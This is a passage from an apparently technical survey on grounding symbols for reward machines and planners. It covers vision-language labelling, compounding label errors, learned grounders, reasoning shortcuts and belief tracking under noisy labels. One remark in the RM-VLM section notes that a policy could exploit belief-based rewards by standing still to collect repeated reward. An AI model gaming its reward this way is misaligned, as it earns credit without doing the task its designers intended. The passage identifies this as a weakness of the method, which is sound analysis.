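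*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) restricts the form of the model's answer. The model first lists the objects and their types. For each predicate, it can then choose only from the listed objects of the right type, so it can't call the same block "red" in one place and "red square" in another. The prompt contains a few worked examples.

They measured objects, predicates and goals separately with the F1 score. This combines the share of reported symbols that are correct with the share of true symbols that the model reported, and 1 is perfect. Always answering "no coffee" would score 0. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro include:

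| Scene | Objects | Predicates | Goals | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, photographs | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.944 | 90.0% |
| Cooking, photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 96.7% |
| Tower of Hanoi, photographs | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.710 | 50.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 3D simulation | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 80.0% |
| Kitchen, simulation | 1.000 | 0.851 | 1.000 | not reported |

The last column gives the share of problems a planner solved after receiving the symbols and correct action rules. The model read the goals from text, so the goal scores measure language understanding more than vision. Finding the objects was easiest in almost every scene. In the kitchen, the model identified all the objects but made more errors about their states and relations.

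Small differences in these scores can greatly change how many problems the planner solves. On the photographs of blocks, a smaller model, Mistral Small, scored 0.983 for objects, 0.925 for predicates and 0.934 for goals. These scores are close to Gemini's, but the planner solved only 53.3% of the problems.

Azirar and colleagues also ran ViLaIn, an earlier version of the system in ViLaIn-TAMP, with a smaller Gemini model. When the planner failed, ViLaIn could revise the problem up to two times. On the blocks, this raised the share of solved problems from 37% to 79%, while the predicate score rose only from 0.579 to 0.616 and the goal score fell from 0.958 to 0.943. They point out that ViLaIn makes these revisions without looking at the scene again, and that the revisions are meant to produce a problem the planner can solve. A plan found after such a revision is therefore weaker evidence that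 the symbols are right.

In *UniPlan*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a system in a large office space with 18 doors and more than 100 objects. The system uses photographs, taken in advance, of tables, counters and other furniture. Given an instruction such as "Place the mango into the fridge", it selects the relevant photographs, and GPT-5.2 writes down the objects, their states and the goal. Other programs supply the robot's position, what it is holding, the map and the doors. A planner then combines all this information.

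The system succeeded in about 84% of attempts at 50 tasks, each run four times in four settings. Ye and colleagues classified the failures, as percentages of all attempts:

| Cause of failure | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing symbols for the states of correctly identified objects | 7.49% |
| Missed objects or misread relations between them | 3.69% |
| Failure to select all the relevant places on the map | 3.06% |
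| Misunderstood instruction | 2.03% |

Errors about states caused almost half of the failures. The tests simulated the robot's actions and assumed that each one worked, so a physical robot would fail more often. But Ye and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's extended reasoning to save time, and the model might have made fewer mistakes with it on.

Success depended heavily on how the work was divided. When GPT-5.2 also had to write out the map, success in the settings with closed doors fell from about 85% to 31%. When it received text descriptions instead of photographs, average success fell to 72.5%, because the descriptions left out details that some tasks needed, such as whether a container was empty. Taking the robot's state from its onboard systems also avoids questions like "is the gripper empty?", which GPT-5 often got wrong for the Franka robot in SkillWrapper.

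Azirar and colleagues conclude that current models already read symbols very well and that weak planning is the main bottleneck. Ye and colleagues conclude that future work should concentrate on reading states from images. Their conclusions probably differ because the scenes differ. Coloured blocks have few relations, most of them easy to see, while an office contains many objects whose states matter. Azirar and colleagues' kitchen scores also support Ye and colleagues' conclusion. Models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are now available and may do better, but they weren't tested.

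### From single symbols to whole states

A planner usually needs every symbol in its initial state to be right. If a state has n symbols and each reading is independently correct with probability p, all of them are correct with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per symbol | 5 symbols | 20 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

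A system that reads each symbol with 98% accuracy makes at least one error in a third of states with 20 symbols. To get 95% of such states completely right, it would need 99.74% accuracy on each symbol.

Only errors in symbols that the formula mentions matter, so a small vocabulary helps. The office formula φ mentions only coffee, office and decoration, and at 98% accuracy each, all three are correct in 94% of states. But an agent reads its labels again at every step. If "coffee" has a false alarm in 1% of steps, and these are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%, and a single false alarm is enough to move the reward machine to "coffee fetched".

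Real errors are rarely independent. For 20 symbols with an accuracy of 98% each, the possible range is wide:

| How the errors occur | States with no error |
|---|---|
| never two in the same image | 60% |
| independently | 67% |
| glare in 3% of images makes every reading a coin toss | 87% |
| always all together | 98% |

Images in every row average 0.4 errors each. When errors occur together, more images are completely correct, but the faulty ones contain many errors. On the Franka robot that Yang and colleagues tested, "holding" and "gripper empty" were each correct in 60% of images. Both would be correct in 20% of images if their errors never coincided, 36% if the errors were independent, and 60% if they always coincided.

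Some dependence comes from the meanings of the symbols. If each of five objects is in one of four places, there are 20 propositions but only five choices. Suppose the model picks the right place for each object 98% of the time. A wrong choice makes two propositions wrong, one for the true place and one for the chosen place, so the accuracy per proposition is 99%. If the propositions were independent, 82% of states would be error-free. The correct figure is 0.98⁵, or 90%.

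*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) uses such constraints. It gets a probability for each proposition from a vision-language model and treats the propositions as independent unless the designer has specified that one excludes or implies another. Correlations the designer has not specified can make the planner consider too many possible states and act too cautiously.

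Errors also repeat over time. A majority vote over three independent readings would reduce an error rate of 2% to about 0.1%. But if the model misreads a sponge because its colour matches the background, it will probably make the same mistake in all three pictures taken from the same angle, so the robot needs a different view or another sensor.

### Choosing by what is available

A designer with access to a simulator should read the symbols from its variables during training and check that the code doesn't depend on details of one particular map. If the robot will later rely on a camera, the same code can label rendered images to train a classifier. The designer should still test the classifier on real photographs, since they can differ from rendered images in ways that affect its answers.

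If the designer has no simulator but has a budget for labels, a classifier is a good choice when the vocabulary is small and the robot will use it often. A classifier is fast, and the designer can add examples wherever it fails. Some of the budget should go to labeling states that the trained agent visits, because these may look quite different from the original data.

With neither, a designer can start with a vision-language model, but should still label a few hundred images by hand to measure its errors on each predicate. The model's slowness limits its use in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained their agents for 2.5 to 20 million steps per task, and at one second per reading, 10 million readings would take 116 days. Planning needs far fewer readings, often only one set per plan. For reinforcement learning, the designer can have the model label a fixed dataset once and train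 a small classifier on those labels. At the same speed, labeling 500,000 images would take less than six days, but the classifier would also learn the model's systematic mistakes.

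## Learning the grounding from reward alone

A designer who has no labelled images may still be able to judge whether a whole attempt at a task succeeded. In 2024, Umili and colleagues introduced Neural Reward Machines, which learn the meanings of symbols from such judgements. Their agent starts with a finite-state machine that describes its task using symbols such as "pickaxe" and "door", but it can't yet recognise these objects in images. It learns to recognise them by comparing the rewards it receives with the rewards the machine predicts.

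### How a reward error reaches the classifier

The method assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each moment, with a separate symbol for an empty cell. A neural network g with weights θ, called the grounder, assigns a probability to each symbol. The machine then passes these probabilities on:

pₜ = g_θ(sₜ)

uₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · uₜ₋₁Mᵢ

rₜ = uₜB

Here pₜ lists the probability of each symbol at moment t, uₜ the probability of each machine state, and rₜ the probability of each possible reward. The matrix Mᵢ has a 1 wherever symbol i takes the machine from the row's state to the column's state, and B links each state to its reward. If the grounder assigns probability 1 to a single symbol at every moment, the equations give the same result as an ordinary reward machine.

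Suppose that a robot has to visit the coffee machine and then the office, and earns 1 when it finishes. It receives image x₁ at the coffee machine and x₂ at the office. The untrained grounder gives these probabilities:

| Image | coffee | office | empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

1. After x₁, the machine is in the state "coffee fetched" with probability 0.4.
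2. After x₂, the task is finished with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the predicted chance of a reward of 1 is also 0.2.
3. The robot receives the reward. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed reward, or −ln 0.2 = 1.61.
4. The loss falls if the grounder raises "coffee" for x₁ or "office" for x₂. The slopes are −1/0.4 = −2.5 and −1/0.5 = −2.
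5. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, carries these slopes back to the weights θ. The matrices stay fixed because the agent already knows the task.

If the two probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.6, the predicted chance of the reward becomes 0.3 and the loss drops to 1.20, even though nobody has told the robot what either image shows.

The agent learns its policy at the same time. The policy receives the raw state and the estimated machine state uₜ, which is unreliable at first. Every 120 episodes, the program retrains the grounder on the episodes it has collected.

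Umili and colleagues found that this works poorly when rewards are too sparse. For example, a machine for visiting three items in any order has eight states. If only the last step earns a reward, failed attempts provide almost no information. A successful attempt shows that the last image was one of the three items, but not which one. The researchers therefore added reward shaping, which gave the eight states four values based on their distance from the goal.

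With this help, agents that learned their own grounding earned almost as much reward as agents with the correct labelling function, especially when the raw state was a pair of coordinates. Recurrent networks, which had to learn to summarize the past without the machine, generally did much worse.

### One grounder for thousands of formulas

Pannacci and colleagues extended the method to an agent that follows many formulas with a single grounder. At each step, the program uses the most likely symbol to progress the formula. The policy then receives the image and the remaining formula, which is encoded as in LTL2Action. If the grounder misreads a symbol, the policy receives the wrong remaining task.

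They trained on a fixed set of 10,000 formulas, because translating new formulas into machines during training would take too much computation. Each formula has its own machine, but the errors from all the machines train the same grounder. The program keeps an episode for training the grounder if the reward was 1 or −1. It also keeps an episode with no reward if the progressed formula was "true" or "false", since some symbol must then have been wrong.

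The agent sees images in both test worlds. One is a 7-by-7 grid with five kinds of item, and the other, FlatWorld, is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones. The layout changes at random in every episode. Umili and colleagues had used a fixed layout. Pannacci and colleagues point out that this makes grounding as simple as recognising one image for each symbol.

The comparison includes the only earlier method for following new formulas without a known grounding, which Kuo, Katz and Barbu published in 2020. It trains a small recurrent network for each proposition and each logical operator, then connects these networks in the shape of the formula's syntax tree. It never outputs symbols that a person could check. The table gives average returns, where 1 means the agent always succeeded and −1 means it always violated the formula.

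| Tasks | Formulas | Learned grounding | Kuo's method | Known grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences | as in training | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| | longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| | more sequences at once | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Grid, avoiding one item throughout | as in training | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| | longer sequences | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| | more sequences at once | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |
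| FlatWorld, sequences | as in training | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| | longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| | more sequences at once | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, avoiding one zone throughout | as in training | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| | longer sequences | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| | more sequences at once | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

On the grid, the grounder settled within the first million frames, about 5% of the training run. It learned faster on avoidance tasks than on sequence tasks, because touching the forbidden item immediately gives a reward of −1, whereas a sequence task gives no reward until the agent completes it. Kuo's method may be at a disadvantage on these tasks, which are much longer than the ones in the original work.

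Every method failed on the avoidance tasks in FlatWorld, even the one given the true labels. The learned grounder still labelled more than 95% of the images correctly. The agent could recognise the zones but never learned to move between them safely, so a low return does not necessarily mean the grounding is bad.

Only the formulas changed at test time, so the results don't show how well an agent can reground its symbols after a change of camera. A designer could try to reground them by keeping the formulas and training a new grounder on the new images, but this would require correct rewards in the new surroundings. In these experiments, the rewards came from the true labels.

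### Learning the machine as well

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, no longer assume that the agent knows its task. The equations stay the same, but M and B now contain adjustable numbers. A temperature setting pushes each row of these matrices toward a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the result resembles an ordinary machine.

Dewidar and Umili repeated the 2024 experiments and compared their system with recurrent networks. Their system generally received more reward, with the largest advantage on tasks that included something to avoid. Allowing the machine 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. However, they gave it the true number of symbols, which a designer often wouldn't know.

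This system solves a different problem from the one a written goal is meant to solve. The designer has no formula to carry to the next environment, only a machine that the system inferred from rewards, whose symbols are numbered, not named. Someone would have to inspect the images that trigger symbol 3 to find out whether it means "door".

### Renamings that keep every reward

If the robot in the earlier example may visit the coffee machine and the office in either order, the predicted chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.29. The first product comes from the correct reading of the two images, and the second from the reverse. Training can increase either product, and it tends to favor whichever is larger at the start. With different random starting weights, the grounder could learn to label the coffee machine "office" and the office "coffee" and still predict every reward correctly.

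Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Let α be a map that replaces each symbol with one from the same list, possibly itself. α is a shortcut if it changes at least one symbol, yet the machine produces the same rewards from the replaced labels as from the true ones in every recorded history. Umili and colleagues call a shortcut "unremovable" if the rewards match in all possible histories, because more data can't eliminate it.

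Take the five symbols coffee, mail, office, decoration and empty, exactly one of which is true at a time. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. If the task is to visit coffee, mail and office in any order, a map keeps every reward under two conditions:

- It may reorder coffee, mail and office among themselves, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possibilities.
- It must send decoration and empty to either of those two symbols, since neither affects the task. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities.

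That leaves 6 × 4 = 24 maps, one of which is correct. If the only symbols are coffee, office and empty, and the robot must visit coffee before office, then each symbol has a different role and only the correct map remains.

Umili and colleagues counted the surviving maps, including the correct one, for eight tasks over five symbols, a to e. The middle column shows how each count arises.

| Task | Possibilities | Maps left |
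|---|---|---|
| a and b in any order | 2 × 27 | 54 |
| a, b and c in any order | 6 × 4 | 24 |
| a before b | 1 × 27 | 27 |
| a before b, and c at any time | 1 × 4 | 4 |
| a and b in any order, never c | 2 × 1 × 4 | 8 |
| a and b in any order, never c or d | 2 × 4 × 1 | 8 |
| a before b, never c | 1 × 1 × 4 | 4 |
| a before b, never c or d | 1 × 4 × 1 | 4 |

The first four tasks have an average of 27.3 surviving maps, and the four with something to avoid average 6. Most of these maps confuse symbols that the formula doesn't mention. A designer can count the surviving maps before training, since the algorithm takes less than a second on average for either group.

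None of these maps changes the goal as long as the formula stays the same, because the rewards don't change. So unremovable shortcuts do no harm if a designer only wants to keep one formula and reground it from reward in a new building.

A grounding learned from one formula can fail when the designer writes another formula over the same symbols. An agent trained to visit coffee, mail and office may not distinguish decorations from empty floor, so it would fail to follow a new instruction to avoid decorations. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a more serious case. A car learns from the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. It may label pedestrians as red lights and still stop correctly every time. Later, someone adds a rule that in an emergency the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is in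 the road during an emergency, the car labels the pedestrian as a red light, detects no pedestrians and drives on.

Other shortcuts are possible only because the training histories are incomplete, and they can change the goal even if the formula stays the same. Suppose the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, and the robot earns a reward only at the end. A grounder that also labels the empty corridor as "coffee" will predict every reward correctly. In a building with a direct route to the office, the robot will walk there without coffee and record a successful delivery.

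More data of the same kind may not help. Marconato and colleagues review proofs for networks that can represent any assignment of symbols to inputs. If several combinations of symbols lead to the same outcome, such a network can predict every outcome correctly and still get the symbols completely wrong. Applying the same classifier to each input separately rules out some of these wrong assignments. Suppose one classifier learns to read two handwritten bits, each 0 or 1, from a single outcome. It must read them correctly to predict their sum, but it could swap 0 and 1 and still predict whether they differ.

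Even then, the evidence about each symbol can be weak. In one of the results they review, the system reads k inputs with the same classifier, and repeating one symbol k times gives a different outcome from repeating any other symbol k times. The error rate for symbols is then at most proportional to the kth root of the error rate for outcomes. With k = 3, an outcome error rate of one in a million guarantees only that the symbol error rate is at most a constant times one in a hundred.

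### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more general argument about language, notably in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). If an interpretation makes all the true sentences of a language true, we can construct another from any permutation π of the objects in the world. Each name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and each predicate that applied to x now applies to π(x). The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its truth value. In Putnam's example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees after the change, but "a cat is on a mat" is true in the same circumstances as before. The structure of the true sentences therefore doesn't determine what the words refer to.

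The system by Dewidar and Umili comes closest to this. Because it learns both the grounder and the machine, shuffling the grounder's five symbols and the matrices Mᵢ in the same way leaves the rewards unchanged. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such versions, and no amount of reward can distinguish between them.

The parallel is only partial when the formula is known. The matrices are then fixed, so the two changes no longer cancel out, except where the formula treats symbols alike. In the coffee, mail and office task, the rewards depend on where the robot went, which lets them rule out 3,101 of the 3,125 maps. When the robot stands at the coffee machine, its position determines both the image it receives and its progress toward the reward.

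Some philosophers answered Putnam along similar lines, arguing that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this was "just more theory", since one can reinterpret the word "cause" too. David Lewis objected that the causal account requires the right connection to exist, not a true sentence about it. His objection is convincing for the robot, because a labelled image changes the grounder's weights directly, without the robot first having to interpret a sentence about labels. The feature detectors that Harnad proposed depend on the same kind of causal connection.

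One labelled image for each of the five symbols is thus enough to rule out every renaming except the correct one. These five labels don't determine how the grounder will classify an unfamiliar make of coffee machine, because many different networks can label all five images correctly and still label a new image differently from one another.

### Ruling out the wrong meanings

Training on several tasks helps because a map must preserve the rewards of all of them. For the five office symbols, three tasks are enough:

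| Training tasks | Maps left |
|---|---|
| coffee, mail and office in any order | 24 |
| the same, plus coffee and mail in any order without touching a decoration | 2 |
| the same two, plus coffee before mail | 1 |

The second task separates decoration from empty floor and the office from the other two places. The third separates coffee from mail. Results from Pannacci and colleagues support this approach, since their grounder learned accurate labels from thousands of formulas without the reward shaping that Umili and colleagues had needed for single tasks. A designer who wants a robot to do only one task could add a few others during training to help it learn these distinctions.

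Denser reward helps the agent exclude wrong maps with far fewer histories. If the agent could experience every possible history, a reward only at the end of the coffee, mail and office task would leave the same 24 maps as a reward for each step. In the building where every route passes the coffee machine, a small reward on reaching the machine would show at once that the corridor isn't "coffee".

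Even if the data exclude every wrong map, the learner may not find the right one. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained systems to read the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from their sums. The first training set contained only 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A system can satisfy all four by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, by reading them as 3, 2 and 3, or by reading them as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. The table gives the percentage of digits that each system then read correctly:

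| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All four systems combine a neural network with logical rules. Two used the extra sums, although Takemura and Inoue's own method needed more of them than logic alone requires. The other two didn't improve. Takemura and Inoue attribute this to how the systems connect the network's outputs to the rules. That may be part of the reason, but DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below what guessing would achieve, so its training may also have gone wrong in some other way.

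Labelling a few examples is more direct. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) combines this with prototypes. A network turns each image into a point, and a symbol's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled images. The closer a new image's point is to a prototype, the more probable that symbol is. For example, if the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the nearer symbol has a probability of 88%. Training on the outcomes then moves the points, but an image's resemblance to the labelled examples still affects how its point moves.

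They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, with only certain combinations in the training data. The table gives the F1 score for reading the digits when two different systems use each remedy:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| the network must also reconstruct the image | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| an entropy term, which discourages using only a few symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 |
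| labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| all three together | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| one label per digit, with altered copies, used to pretrain the network | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| one label per digit, with prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Ten labels with prototypes helped more than hundreds of labels for only two of the digits. On a second test with coloured shapes, one label for each shape and colour raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94. Pretraining without prototypes reached 0.91, so most of the gain probably came from the labels themselves. The score fell to 0.65 when one symbol had no label, and to 0.42 when two had none.

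Real images were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 pictures from a car's camera, each with 21 yes-or-no answers about the reasons for the car's actions. DeepProbLog's score for these reasons rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain. In their theoretical argument for using so few labels, they assume that all images of a symbol lie closest to the same prototype. That is plausible for a handwritten 4 but less so for pedestrians in traffic, who differ in size, posture and lighting and are often partly hidden by other objects.

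## Acting when the symbols may be read wrongly

A robot has to act even when its classifier misreads some images, and one mistake can affect the rest of the task because a reward machine's state depends on earlier labels. If the classifier reports coffee at the water cooler, the reward machine for the office task moves to "coffee fetched", where it no longer responds to coffee. Even if every later label is correct, the machine will still be in the wrong state when the robot reaches the office. A missed coffee is easier to correct because the machine stays in its first state and the robot can go back. A false report of a decoration ends the task immediately.

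In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such mistakes add up, using a task in GeoGrid, the grid of coloured shapes, that requires visiting all six objects in a set colour order. When they flipped 0.5% of the true labels at random, the machine ended up in a wrong state in 15% of episodes. This rose to 46% when they flipped 2% of the labels and 75% when they flipped 5%.

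### Three ways to track the machine's state

Li and colleagues, whose mining robot confuses gold with pyrite, replace the labelling function with a model that makes a guess from the agent's past observations and actions. They compare three ways of using such guesses:

- Naive tracking takes the model's best guess as the true label and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each machine state, and updates it with the probability of each label.
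- Temporal dependency modelling predicts the belief directly from the whole history.

If b(v) is the current belief in machine state v and P(σ) is the model's probability for label σ, independent updating computes

b′(u) = Σ b(v) · P(σ)

where the sum covers all pairs of v and σ for which the machine moves from v to u.

This goes wrong when the robot digs several times at a cell it believes has a 0.3 chance of holding gold. After one dig, the belief in "gold obtained" is 0.3. The second dig raises it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7^k, or 0.97 for ten digs. The correct belief remains 0.3, because the cell either yields gold every time or never does. For the mine, Li and colleagues fix this by counting only the first dig at each cell. In larger worlds, where no such simple rule is available, they train a recurrent network on histories labeled with the true machine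 state.

### Equivalence to a partially observable problem

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. Li and colleagues prove that acting with an unreliable labelling model is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, u), the environment's state and the machine's state. The argument is short:

1. The environment's state s changes as before, and u follows the machine's table and the true label. The pair therefore has ordinary transition probabilities, and the reward depends only on the current step.
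2. The agent's observations stay the same.
3. The labelling model computes its guesses from the agent's own history. For any policy that uses these guesses, there is one that uses only the history, behaves identically and earns the same return.

A better labelling model therefore can only make the best behaviour easier to learn, not change which behaviour is best. Easier learning mattered a great deal in the experiments, since agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of the four test worlds.

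Li and colleagues also conclude that, with the best possible model, all three trackers would be right if the observations reveal the full state. Otherwise, even with that model, only temporal dependency modelling is guaranteed to be right. Suppose a robot picks up a lidded cup that is equally likely to hold coffee or tea, and later lifts the lid and finds tea. The belief in "coffee fetched" should fall from 0.5 to 0. Naive tracking can't represent the 0.5, and independent updating can't lower it, because the machine has no transition out of "coffee fetched" that would undo the mistake.

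### What the agents did

Two of the test worlds add hidden facts to the tracking problem. In Traffic Light, an agent with a forward-facing camera drives to a package and returns home, where it receives a penalty if it ran a red light on the way. In Kitchen, an agent starts in the foyer of a house and must leave only when three chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the agent can't check until it enters the kitchen.

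| World | Naive tracking | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several cells, then delivers |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and finishes the chores | stays outside the kitchen | enters and finishes the chores |

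The agent that reversed couldn't see the light, which is red less than half the time, so naive tracking always recorded no violation. In the foyer, independent updating treated each step as a new one-in-three chance that a chore was done. After ten steps, this gives each chore a 0.98 probability of being done and all three together about 0.95, when the true chance of all three is 1 in 27, or about 0.04.

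Naive tracking succeeded in Kitchen partly by luck. Each chore had a one in three chance of starting out done, which is less than a half, so naive tracking recorded every chore as unfinished and the agent went into the kitchen. If the chance had been 0.6, the same rule would have recorded every chore as done.

The agents received the true rewards throughout training. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues also kept training the labelling models on data from the agents' own behaviour, so neither wrong rewards nor a shortage of data can explain the failures in those two environments.

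In every world, temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels, but it gives up some of the flexibility of a symbolic goal. Its network predicts the states of one machine, so a designer who changes the formula needs new training data. A model that predicts symbols works with any machine defined over those symbols. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that there may be too little data to train on when transitions are rare.

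### Using known error rates

Parac, Ardon and colleagues try to keep the symbols reusable and still correct for mistakes. In their system, RM-VLM, a language model turns an English task into a reward machine, and a vision-language model labels the images. Both roles go to the same model, Gemma-4-31B. The belief update uses three quantities for each symbol:

- the true-positive rate, which is how often the model reports the symbol when it is true
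- the false-positive rate, which is how often it reports the symbol when it is false
- a prior, which is the chance that the symbol is true in a given machine state before the model looks

The office machine has two states, "no coffee yet" and "coffee fetched". Suppose the prior for "coffee" is 0.05 in both states, and the rates are 0.9 and 0.1. The robot starts without coffee, and the model reports coffee.

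1. The chance that coffee is there and the model reports it is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.
2. The chance of a false alarm is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.
3. The belief in "coffee fetched" is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32.

Now the robot stands still and the model reports coffee again. A share of 0.095/0.14, or 68%, of the remaining doubt survives each positive reading, so the belief rises to 1 − 0.68² = 0.54. The right answer depends on why the model might be wrong:

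| Positive readings of one scene | RM-VLM's update | Correct if each reading errs separately | Correct if the same error repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.86 | over 0.99 | 0.32 |

With this prior, the update treats the presence of coffee as a new coin toss at every moment, as independent updating does in the gold mine. The update is too cautious if a second look provides new evidence and too confident if it doesn't.

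RM-VLM can use a different prior for lasting facts. In the robot experiments, the prior probability that a drawer is open is 0.005 in the machine state before the robot opens it and 0.995 in the state reached by opening it. With the same error rates, three successive reports of an open drawer raise the belief from 0.005 to 0.04, 0.31 and then 0.80. These priors correctly represent that drawers stay open, and later reports of a closed drawer can lower the belief. But the same mistake made three times also raises the belief to 0.80, because the update still assumes that the model's errors are independent over time.

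It also assumes that errors on different symbols in one image are independent. In an example from GeoGrid, every object has both a colour and a shape. If the model outputs "red" without a shape, the belief that the agent has reached a red object rises only to 0.06. If it outputs both "red" and "circle", the belief is 0.84, because two independent false alarms would rarely coincide. If these two false alarms always occurred together, the same output would justify a belief of only about 0.22.

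The belief also determines the agent's reward in RM-VLM, whereas Li and colleagues used the true rewards. The agent's reward is the increase in its expected total reward under the current belief. If fetching coffee is worth 1, the first report at the water cooler gives the agent 0.32, and the second gives it another 0.22 for standing still. A policy trained to maximise reward could learn to exploit this.

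### Results in three worlds

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested RM-VLM on four tasks in each of three simulated worlds. They compared it with imitation of the recorded behaviour and with two methods in which the vision-language model judges the whole task. The table gives the range of success rates over the four tasks. For the alternatives, it uses the best of the three on each task.

| World | What the agent does | Best alternative | RM-VLM |
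|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | visits coloured shapes on a grid | 0–34% | 95–100% |
| OGBench-Scene | moves a drawer, a window, locks and a cube with a robot arm | 2–73% | 53–98% |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | collects boxes and balls, seen from its own viewpoint | 18–44% | 56–93% |

People wrote the propositions, machines and priors for these runs, although the language model reproduced them almost perfectly in separate tests. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also needed true labels for some trajectories to measure the error rates, and used the agents' true success to choose the best version of each policy.

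The labels in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup were so accurate that all the trackers did about equally well. On the robot arm's tasks, they differed:

| Task | Naive tracking | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
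| Cube in the drawer, window open | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The new update doesn't account for all of the improvement, because RM-VLM's machines also had states, such as "unlocked", that the machines for naive tracking and independent updating lacked. These states record that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, which by itself blocks some false reports.

The model's mistakes in this world were partly systematic. It read "window open" correctly in 59% of frames, less than the 64% it would have scored by always answering "no". Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained a small network on the model's labels. The network was 82% accurate on the drawer, up from the model's 75%, because training on many examples averages out scattered errors. On the window, it was still only 58% accurate. RM-VLM nevertheless did well on the two tasks that involve opening the window, so a policy can still work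 despite systematic errors. Closing and locking both the drawer and the window was harder. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same labels, but did worse on the two cube tasks.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also added artificial errors to two GeoGrid tasks. One is the task with six objects, and the other requires visiting three colours while avoiding triangles. The table gives success rates:

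| Labels flipped | Six objects: naive | Independent | RM-VLM | Avoid triangles: naive | Independent | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% | 42% | 59% | 79% |

A rough estimate of the error rate may be enough when errors are rare. On the task with six objects, the agent did no worse when it assumed half the true rate. When it assumed twice the true rate, performance fell by two percentage points with 2% of labels wrong, but with 5% wrong, its belief spread so widely that it learned nothing.

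Each flip in these tests was independent of the others, as the update assumes, so the tests don't cover errors that repeat from frame to frame, such as the misreading of the sponge.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

If the designer doesn't know the task's structure, the agent has to infer the reward machine from the same unreliable labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this, Prob-IRM, and tested it on grids. The 2026 version by Parac and colleagues replaces the table of action values with neural networks so that it also works in continuous worlds.

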